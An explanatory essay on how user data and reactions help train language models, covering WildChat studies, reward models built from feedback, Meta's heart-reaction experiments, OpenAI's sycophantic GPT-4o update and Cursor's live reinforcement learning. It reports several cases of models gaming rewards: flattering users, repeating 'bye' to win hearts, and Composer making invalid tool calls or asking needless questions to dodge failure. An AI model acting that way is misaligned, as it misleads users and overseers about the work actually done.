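The best argument for real data is that models leave out rare things. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, work out what follows from this. They assume that a few pieces of knowledge come up constantly and very many come up seldom, so that the item ranked *i* appears with a probability proportional to

i^(−β)

where β is greater than 1, and a higher β makes rare items rarer. They assume that synthetic data follows the same pattern down to some rank *k* and then stops, because a model that generates text usually discards its least likely options.

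An item of rank *k* first turns up after roughly *k*^β examples. Up to that point real and synthetic examples are equally useful, and a model trained on either improves fast. Beyond rank *k*, only the real examples help. If they make up a share π of the data, the model begins to learn the rare items once the total reaches about

k^β / π

Suppose β is 2 and the synthetic data stops at rank 100. The model needs about 10,000 examples to learn the common items. If only a tenth of the data is real, it needs about 100,000 to learn the rare ones, and it barely improves between those two points. Those 100,000 include 10,000 real examples, as many as the model would have needed with no synthetic data. In this theory, synthetic data doesn't help the model learn rare items, so a developer can't make up for missing real examples by generating more.

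Wang and colleagues found this pattern in small tasks, such as classifying images whose categories had known frequencies, but did not test it on chatbot users' prompts. The sharp cut-off is also too strict for prompts, because a large model has learned about many rare things from the web, and a developer can ask it to write specific kinds of unusual requests. But the developer has to know which kinds to ask for. If a model made up a request like the shop owner's, it would probably attach a tidy file in which every order had a date.

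In pretraining, well-made synthetic text has done better than this theory might suggest. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 standard tests. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports 46.2% for 20 billion tokens of real web text. Training on half of that text twice gave 45.5%, and replacing the repeat with continuations written by another model brought the score back to 46.2%. DatologyAI's own method, BeyondWeb, which rewrites web pages in many formats, reached 50.4%. The model that wrote the continuations was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge that the real half lacked.

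Maini and colleagues also tested whether pretraining text should be more conversational, by raising the share of conversation while keeping the total amount of text the same. People mostly use language models by talking to them, yet GPT-4o classed less than 2.7% of a sample of web text as conversational. A separate classifier, which counted audio transcripts, customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums as conversation, put the share at 3.67%.

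| Conversational share of the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3.67% (as on the web) | 43.2% |
| 10% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 44.1% |

The gain was at most 0.9 points, and nearly all of it came by the time the share reached 20%. Rewriting pages produced a gain several times as large. The text came from the public web, not chat logs, and the tests were multiple-choice questions, which can't measure how well a model holds a conversation. Chat logs might also contain facts that forum posts don't. But a company shouldn't expect much from adding its logs to pretraining just because they are conversations, and a rival can get a similar effect from forums.

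### Tasks, style and skills

The lesson a model learns most reliably from real prompts seems to be which tasks to expect. This explains why 13,000 well-chosen examples could beat a million exercises. A company needs little data to learn its users' mix of requests. If 4.2% of all messages concern programming, as on ChatGPT's consumer plans, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate between 3.8% and 4.6%. Singh and colleagues add that a developer can use prompts without training on them, either to decide how much of each kind of other data to include or to have a model write similar prompts.

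Real prompts can also improve a model's style and phrasing. A model trained on messy requests handles them better, and one trained on what people like to read gets higher ratings. The gains can be large. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on about 6,000 prompts with answers from Google's Gemini and 7,500 without answers. Its score on WildBench, which runs from −100 to 100, rose from −7.0 to 50.4, above GPT-4o's 46.2. Its score on a corrected version of MMLU stayed at 70.0.

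A few thousand prompts probably did not make so small a model better than GPT-4o in general, and it scored only 22.9 on ArenaHard against GPT-4o's 32.1. More likely, the training drew out abilities the model had from pretraining and taught it to present them well. Prompts alone don't contain solutions, so any new knowledge must come from elsewhere, such as the reward model, a stronger model's answers or an automatic check.

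There is therefore little evidence that prompts teach new skills, but the experiments were poorly suited to finding it. They used ordinary chat requests and small models, and mostly tested general helpfulness. Jin and colleagues wanted to study harder problems but found no open dataset of real people working through complex reasoning with a model, so they had to simulate users asking mathematics questions. Companies' logs of such tasks may have no public equivalent. The clearest evidence of how much these logs can teach comes from programming, where a developer can often check the result automatically.

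The mix of requests also keeps changing. On Chatbot Arena, prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A company with a live product notices such a change within days, and a small service would notice it almost as soon as a large one. Anyone relying on a public dataset has to wait for the next release.

The number of users matters more for rare requests. Suppose one message in a million asks for help with an obscure customs form. ChatGPT would receive about 2,600 such messages a day, a service with a hundredth of the traffic would receive about 26, and the whole of WildChat would contain two or three. If a model can learn the task from a few dozen examples, the smaller service would have enough within a few days. The smaller service is at the greatest disadvantage for requests so rare that it sees almost none. But to train on such requests,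 either company must find them among millions of others and work out what a good answer would have been.

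## What users' reactions add to training

A developer that finds a rare request in its logs still needs to know what a good answer looks like. The person who made the request is the best one to ask, and she may already have replied. When the shop owner wrote that her script broke on a missing date, she told the company something about her files that no paid reviewer could have known. But most users never send such a message, and those who do are sometimes wrong.

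### How often users give a verdict

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to classify users' replies to 10,000 answers from the extended release of WildChat. About 82% of the replies gave no clear verdict on the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

Jin and colleagues seem to have found much more feedback, since they classed 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts with feedback. That percentage includes the first message in each conversation, which can't be a reaction to anything. Among follow-ups alone, the figure is 36%, about twice the 17% of messages that Peng and colleagues found to be negative.

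The two groups mean different things by feedback. Jin and colleagues counted any message that returned to the same request and refined it, such as when a user who had received 20 ideas for summer-camp themes asked for 20 more creative ones. Peng and colleagues told their model to accept only strong, explicit evidence and to treat every doubtful message as neutral. Asking for more creative ideas hints at disappointment but doesn't state it. When Peng and colleagues read a sample of 200 messages themselves, they found that about 14% of the neutral ones were questions about the answer just given. Adding these to the negative messages gives roughly 28%, which closes about half of the gap. So developers can learn something about what the user wanted from around a third of follow-ups, but users say that the answer was bad in only about a sixth.

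Feedback is most common in long conversations. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

Sorting messages automatically was unreliable until recently. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared GPT-4o mini's labels with those of people who had read 109 whole conversations. The model's labels matched theirs on 55% of messages, and they agreed with only 30% of its negative labels. Peng and colleagues used a much larger model, which did better, and found few errors in the labels they checked by hand.

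Users' actions, such as copying an answer, are more common than written feedback but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether she had a reason to act. Suppose that 80% of users like a chatbot's answers to factual questions and 5% of those users copy them, while 50% like its draft emails and 60% of those users copy them. Users then copy 4% of the factual answers and 30% of the emails. A developer who took copying as approval would conclude that the emails were much better, although users liked the factual answers more often.

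### A reward model trained on users' reactions

Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary conversations could replace the preference pairs that developers usually buy or generate. They removed conversations that needed images, web searches or outside documents, as well as those in languages other than English and Chinese. They then used gpt-oss-120b to sort each user reaction into one of five levels: explicit rejection, pointing out an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

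Because praise is so rare, the researchers then looked for more of it among the neutral messages. If a user reacted positively within two turns of a neutral message on a similar subject, they counted the neutral message as positive too. This added about 12,310 cases and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They also corrected about 572 labels where users had complained because the model rightly refused a dangerous request. Finally, they dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000.

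These steps rely heavily on inference about users who said little. The published figures imply that roughly 55,000 of the 186,000 cases, or nearly 30%, are positive, although only 1% of follow-ups contain clear praise. The labelling instructions also allowed gpt-oss-120b to settle unclear cases by looking at the answer itself, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a wrong or unsafe one as a rejection. Those labels reflect the model's opinion rather than the user's, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many cases were labelled this way.

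Their training method doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each answer has a label *y* from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimizes

−Σ [ 1(y > k) log P(y > k) + 1(y ≤ k) log(1 − P(y > k)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(·) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The answer's score is

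R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

The shop owner's complaint would put the first script at level 2. Training would then push the first probability towards one and the other two towards zero, which brings the score close to 2. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming they are equally far apart. It also makes scores comparable between prompts, whereas the usual Bradley–Terry training only teaches a model which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

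Peng and colleagues compared the result, WildReward, with eight reward models that other groups had trained, mostly on the usual preference pairs. The tests measured how often each model picked the better answer.

| Test | WildReward (8B) | Best of the eight others | WildReward's place among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% | 8th |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% | 6th |
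| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% | 2nd |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% | 1st |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% | 5th |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% | 1st |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% | 4th |

WildReward did best at judging whether answers are correct and on the hard level of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer or looks more polished. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. It was only average at predicting which answer people prefer, which is odd for a model that learned from people's reactions. One possible reason is the base model, Qwen3, which is newer than most of the models behind WildReward's rivals. Peng and colleagues didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison, so some of the advantage on correctness may come from Qwen3 or from gpt-oss-120b's labels.

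The 572 corrected refusals are 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect on the model. On requests that a model should refuse, the smaller, 4B version of WildReward preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. Without them, it had learned from a few hundred angry users that refusing is bad. With the corrections, its score on harmless requests that a model should answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so it had also come to prefer refusals too often. User feedback is therefore risky to train on for subjects where few people react and those who do have a particular motive.

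Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts from a public collection, and was trained to prefer the answer WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Its average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, a rival reward model. When the answers came from the original model and stayed fixed throughout training, the average reached only 58.6.

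This last comparison confirms that on-policy data matters, but it also shows that a developer without it can learn from reactions to another company's product, if it can get the logs. The users in WildChat were reacting to OpenAI's models, and the reward model transferred their preferences to a Meta model that none of them had used. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so other developers can now use it for free.

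### More data and more users

The flywheel argument depends on reactions staying useful as they accumulate, and Peng and colleagues ran the most relevant public test of this. They trained reward models on two series of increasingly large datasets. At each size, one dataset came from ten times as many users as the other. Performance generally improved with size, and at each size the data from more users produced the better model.

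Jin and colleagues found the same thing using a different method. They compared training data from 1,268 users, who contributed a few exchanges each, with the same amount of data from ten users. The larger group's data gave better results, and the advantage grew with the amount of data.

Both results support the claim that having many users is valuable apart from the amount of data they produce. A model that learns from only ten people will pick up their quirks. A group of paid annotators has a similar weakness, because it is small and follows one set of instructions.

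But neither experiment reaches the scale at which the largest companies compete. Each of the 186,000 cases comes from one user, so Peng and colleagues cannot have compared groups of more than 186,000 people. A service with a million users could collect that many cases from different people if about one in five gave a usable verdict. The curves show that a startup with a few hundred customers is missing some of the benefit of having more users, but not whether 900 million users are better than 10 million.

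### Rewriting answers with the user's help

Users who complain can also say what was wrong, which helps a model write a better answer. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a training method on this idea called reinforcement learning from human interaction. It has two versions.

In the first version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, and direct preference optimization trains it to favour the rewrite. The second version covers requests that drew no feedback. The model summarizes up to five preferences from the user's past conversations, such as a liking for statistics or short answers. It then writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them, taking this profile into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

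These profiles differ a good deal. In a sample of 5,000 users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted full background, and 36% wanted brief answers.

To separate the effect of users' reactions from the effect of extra training, Jin and colleagues also trained models without the reactions. One baseline generated new answers without using the complaint or the original answer. Another scored the 64 answers without a profile. They tested all the models on conversations from 100 other WildChat users, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acting as each user and comparing the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which use general requests without profiles.

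| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wins against ChatGPT, judged as the user | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Scores without user profiles | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Scores with user profiles | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

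Rewrites guided by users' complaints gained 19.5 points on the main test, while rewrites without the complaints gained 13.8, so the complaints account for 5.7 points, a bit under a third of the gain. By the same comparison, profiles added 3.4 points. On the two general tests, neither complaints nor profiles added more than about one point. The main test also suits the method, because the judge sees a profile of the user and the method trains the model to follow such profiles.

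In a blind test, ten people also preferred the trained models to the original 73% to 74% of the time. They didn't compare the guided rewrites with the unguided ones, so this test can't show how much the reactions contributed.

The mix of gains matters for competition because learning to follow profiles is mostly what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. Only the small gains on general tests would be noticeable to every user.

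Most of the benefit also depended on filtering the feedback. Jin and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it at least as high as the original, and they dropped prompts that seemed poor. The gain on user-based tests was more than 20 points with these filters and 2.5 points without them. The reward model came from another company. In this study, users' reactions supplemented ordinary preference data and could not have replaced it.

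The method's link to real users is weaker than its name suggests. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. A user who complained about an essay's length was complaining about ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's may have had a different fault or none.

To simulate users in their mathematics experiments, Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions from a public dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A program turned the first marked error in each solution into a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on rewrites based on these comments raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that vague criticism can help if it is accurate. But someone who asks a chatbot to solve an equation usually can't say which step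 went wrong, so the comments contain more expertise than most real feedback. The experiments also had no baseline of rewrites made without comments.

### When the complaint doesn't help

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reached a less hopeful conclusion with a similar design. It collected conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which users had complained, and had GPT-4o mini write new answers, either from the first request alone or with the complaint included. It then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral 7B, on sets of 20,000 of these answers. A third set came from conversations chosen at random, whether or not the user had complained.

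Using the complaints helped on MT-Bench, the easier of the two tests, but hurt on WildBench. On MT-Bench, Mistral 7B scored 6.32 out of 10 after training on WildChat answers that took the complaints into account, and 5.96 after training on answers to random prompts. On WildBench, it scored 56.2 after training on random prompts, 51.7 after training on prompts that had drawn complaints, and 31.8 after training on answers that used the complaints. The ranking was the same for Vicuna and for data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, although some differences were too small to be reliable.

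One proposed explanation is that WildBench requests are precise, and a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may stop following instructions exactly. For example, if many people who ask for an essay later ask for a longer one, the model learns to write long essays for everyone, including people who wanted a short one.

A direct comparison of the answers supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini answered requests both with and without being given the complaint, and a reward model scored the answers. On WildChat, the answers that used the complaint scored higher only 44% of the time, even when the reward model was also given the complaint. When it was given only the original request, they scored higher 9% of the time.

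This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, who found that guided rewrites beat unguided ones. The difference may be due to which model did the rewriting. Jin and colleagues used the small model under training, which needed the complaint as a guide. GPT-4o mini was stronger than the models the users had complained about, and its unguided rewrites probably fixed most of the faults. If so, complaints are most useful to a developer that has no stronger model to rewrite the answers. The training methods also differed. Jin and colleagues filtered their data and used preference pairs, which worked better in their tests than imitating the good answers alone.

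Praise was an even worse guide than complaints. Prompts that drew positive reactions were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many praised answers came from attempts to get around a model's safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Training that favoured praised answers over criticized ones gave mixed results, and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score. Peng and colleagues' 572 refusals show the reverse problem, in which users criticize a model for refusing a request it should refuse.

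### Telling signal from noise

Wang, Su and colleagues at Tsinghua University and TikTok describe a "signal-or-noise dilemma" that makes noise in user logs hard to remove (*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, 2026). A model can recognize a user's correction as sensible when it agrees with something the model has already partly learned. When a correction is unexpected given what the model has learned, the user may be supplying information the model lacks, or may be mistaken, joking or talking about something else. A model checking its own logs can't distinguish these cases.

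Their method, UNO, avoids the dilemma without solving it. A model first turns each user's feedback into rules, such as "explain technical terms". It then predicts, from the request alone, which rules a good answer should follow, and a second model measures the distance between the predicted rules and the user's actual ones. Wang and colleagues group similar conversations and average this distance, which they call the cognitive gap, within each group. If the gap is small, they train an add-on to the model directly on the improved answers. If it is large, they only train a critic, which comments on the model's draft for the model to revise.

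Bayes' rule shows what the gap can tell a developer. Let α be the share of logs that are useful, and let H and N be the probabilities that a useful log and a noisy one show a small gap. Then the chance that a log with a small gap is noise is

1 / (1 + (α / (1 − α)) × (H / N))

If half of the logs are useful, and useful logs are nine times as likely as noisy ones to show a small gap, then only one in ten small-gap logs is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that useful and noisy logs are about equally likely to show a very large gap, so about half of those logs are noise, the same share as before sorting.

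This is a problem for the flywheel argument, because its supporters value logs for what models don't already know, and a model can't check those logs for itself. It can safely learn automatically only what it has nearly learned already. A company with many users can get around this by comparing their corrections, which Wang and colleagues don't test. If hundreds of accountants independently correct the same mistake in the same way, the correction is unlikely to be noise, though it could still be a common misconception. A company with only three accountants among its users can't make that check, but it can hire an accountant.

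The main tests of UNO used MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a program simulates the user and reacts to each model's own answers. Human judges couldn't distinguish these simulated conversations from real ones. UNO raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 0.8 to 3.9 points on the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Ordinary preference training on the same data lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on two of the groups, and cut another model's score on one group from 46.5 to 32.6 (phi-4). UNO also beat the alternatives in a small test with 1,200 real conversations from Peng and colleagues' dataset, but the judge in that test, WildReward, had been trained on data from the same source.

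Wang and colleagues used simulated users to avoid a problem common in this research. The answers in public logs mostly come from other companies' models, often stronger than the ones under study. A small model trained on those logs may therefore improve through distillation, by copying better answers, whatever the users said. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, for example, training on GPT-4o mini's answers improved both small models whether or not users had complained. Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the answers, but this removed the link between each answer and the user's reaction to it. The public experiments thus lack either real users or real reactions to the model's own answers, while a company with a live product has both.

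### Training on approval in live products

Meta has published two accounts of training on its own users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. They trained a small model to predict these reactions from a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they let users try three versions of a 70B Llama model, with at least a million prompts each.

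| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn, even when the user was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The extra hearts came mostly from role play, relationship advice and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

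A month before Han and colleagues published these results, OpenAI had a similar problem. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after which the model praised users' bad ideas and encouraged angry or anxious ones. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automatic tests had looked good, and users who tried the model before its full release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly wrong, but the company released the update anyway.

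OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Meta's experiment varied only the weight given to users' approval, and the model's tone became more positive as the weight rose. Both companies had plenty of reactions, but these measured how an answer felt, and more of the same data would not have fixed that. OpenAI's Project Lily reviewers now work partly on reducing flattery.

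Meta's second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes a more cautious approach with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight new versions to the public between July 2024 and April 2025, and seven raised engagement in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8% on a measure of how many people used the chatbots and 19.4% on a measure of how much they used them.

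Despite the title, users' reactions played a small part in this. Nie and colleagues took conversations from live traffic, generated alternative answers and paid trained annotators to rank them. They tried predicting five kinds of user reaction, including hearts and written complaints, but kept only the thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes. They used these two reactions to select example answers, and describe using them in reinforcement learning as an open question. Reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the company could control the quality of annotators' judgements.

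Like OpenAI in Project Lily, Meta took the prompts from users and most of the judgments from paid people. It did so even though the product was designed for engagement, and users' behaviour ought to be the best available guide to that.

Reactions may be more useful for measuring models than for training them. Han and colleagues predicted how many hearts each of ten versions of Meta AI's model would receive, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual results. They recommend using such predictions, together with other checks, to stop bad versions before release. Live trials also depend on the number of users. The 28% rise in hearts was far too large to be chance with a million prompts per version, but with a hundred thousand it would have narrowly failed the usual test of statistical significance. ChatGPT receives two million messages in a little over a minute, while a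 service with a thousandth of its traffic would need most of a day to receive as many.

### Small models and old logs

Most of the public experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models such as GPT-4o mini and o3 could write or judge answers in the users' place. The company with the best model has no stronger model to use this way, so the experiments probably understate how much it would gain from users' reactions.

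Better models are also harder for users to judge, however. In 2023 users could easily see when an answer was confused or a script had crashed. Few people can find the flaw in a long, well-written legal memo, and if they approve it, they train the model to write convincing memos, whether or not they are correct. Users remain the only authority on what they wanted and on their own lives and files. But their judgments about whether an expert answer is correct will probably become less useful as models improve, and paid specialists or automatic checks will have to replace them.

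The public logs are also a poor guide to the data a large company holds, because they are mostly old and contain only the typed messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) attributes the shortage of open datasets to the lack of a good method for learning from such data. Jin and colleagues add that people might give more feedback if they knew a model would learn from it.

The leading companies probably don't lack reactions to train on. If ChatGPT's users behave like WildChat's, about 70% of their 2.6 billion daily messages are follow-ups, and 18% of those contain a clear verdict. That comes to more than 300 million verdicts a day, before opt-outs and filters. ChatGPT would match the number of cases in Peng and colleagues' dataset within a minute, and a service with a thousandth of its traffic would do so within a day. The smaller service can learn what people generally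 like, but it has too few verdicts on rare tasks to separate good corrections from bad ones. Having enough of those verdicts is the most plausible advantage that reactions give a large company in chat. Makers of coding assistants have a clearer signal, because a programmer who dislikes a suggestion deletes it. Some of them now train on users' behaviour while the product is running.

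## Coding assistants trained on their users' work

An assistant built into a code editor can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion or rejects it by continuing to type. If she accepts it, the assistant can also record whether she later deletes or rewrites the code. Almost every suggestion therefore gets feedback without the programmer having to explain her choice, whereas most chatbot answers get none.

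A computer can also check much of the work by running the code and its tests, which are short programs that check whether other code does what it should. A company doesn't need users for this, because any developer can take open-source code, have a model change it and run the tests. So although users' reactions are easier to interpret in programming than in any other field, it is also the field where a company can most easily do without them.

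Users' reactions still provide information that tests can't. A test can confirm that the shop owner's script adds up the right months, but not that she wanted monthly totals. Reactions are also imperfect evidence, since a programmer may keep a bug she hasn't noticed or delete good code because her plans changed.

Cursor has explained publicly how it trains on these signals while people use its editor. It first did this with a model that completes code, then with a larger model that writes code.

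### Learning when not to suggest anything

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it in the editor, where she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (reinforcement learning) that the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and that it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

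Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and her next step is sometimes impossible to predict. One solution is to filter out some suggestions. In 2022, the researcher Parth Thakkar found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

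Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to hold back, so they gave it rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when its chance of success, p, is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will make a suggestion only above that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

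The training method is called a policy gradient. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the model makes suggestion *a* when the user's code is in state *s*, and let R(s, a) be the reward. The change to the model that raises the average reward fastest is the average of

R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

over the suggestions the model has made. The second factor is the change that would make a given suggestion more likely. Multiplying by the reward pushes the model towards suggestions that users accepted and away from those they rejected.

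The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the version of the model that Cursor is now updating, which is why on-policy data matters. Suppose an old version often proposed needless comments, users rejected them, and one update fixed the problem. Training on the old log again would keep pushing the model away from a mistake it no longer makes, and the log would not show how users react to its new suggestions. So Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. When the post appeared, releasing a version and collecting the data took between an hour and a half and two hours.

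The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, in the same situations they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes the editor more pleasant to use, but these figures are little evidence that the model got better at writing code.

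### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for its agent, which edits files and runs commands to carry out a whole request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for it:

1. Cursor releases the current version to people who use "Auto", the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
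3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training system works out how to adjust all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to make sure that it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the loop starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The case for it is that computers are much easier to simulate than people. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions, where a simulated computer responds to commands much as a real one would. But a model playing the user makes its own mistakes, and Composer would learn to cater to those as well.

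The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues found users' reactions so noisy that even with on-policy data they needed large batches to make progress. This gives a company with many users an advantage that the experiments on public logs could not detect. A company can't stockpile on-policy data, because each update makes the previous batch out of date. If Cursor spends two hours of its five-hour cycle collecting a batch, a rival with a tenth of the traffic would need 20 hours to collect one as large, and could update its model about once a day instead of nearly five times. The rival could still train this way, though, and Cursor itself has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

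Cursor ran a live trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5 from before and after training on users' work. Users of the later version kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These are probably relative changes rather than percentage points.

These gains are real but small, and the trial can't show much beyond them. Jackson and colleagues don't report the margin of error or how many cycles the gains took. The training rewarded the model for much the same things the trial measured, and the only evidence about its other abilities is that Cursor's tests had found no serious decline. Some of the fall in complaints may also be due to speed, since people are more patient with faster answers.

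### Two ways of gaming the reward

Composer also learned to score well without helping users. To read a file or run a command, it has to make a "tool call" in a particular format. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so those examples never produced a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

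The other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalize asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

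In both cases, doing nothing was safer than trying. This was harmless in the Tab model, where silence is better than a bad guess, but an agent that avoids difficult work is useless. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier for a model in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done, which alerts the company to the flaw. That is true of tricks that annoy people. But Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often while its users were giving it more hearts, and Cursor caught the clarifying questions by watching its own statistics, so companies still have to look for faults themselves.

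Longer tasks will make the loop harder to run. Users usually react to an edit within an hour of Composer suggesting it. If an agent works alone overnight, its user judges the result in the morning, when Cursor may already have replaced that version once or twice. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user is judging a finished job. They also want to adapt Composer to particular organizations. This would be within-user learning in Hagiu and Wright's sense, so it would help Cursor keep customers rather than win new ones.

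### What Composer got from elsewhere

The live training produced changes of two or three per cent. Composer's big improvements came from an open model and from simulated tasks.

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, building it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two further stages of training. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning in copies of Cursor's working environment, where the model tried each task several times and earned rewards for correct, concise code. Cursor's training accounted for about three-quarters of the computing power that went into Composer 2, and Moonshot's for the rest, according to Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026).

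The researchers tested the models with Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files. CursorBench is the company's private test, and the other two tests are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
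| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2's extra training helped most on the test that most resembles Cursor's product. It gained 25 points over Kimi on CursorBench, compared with 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports a higher SWE-bench Multilingual score for Kimi, 73.0, which would reduce the gain on that test to less than a point.

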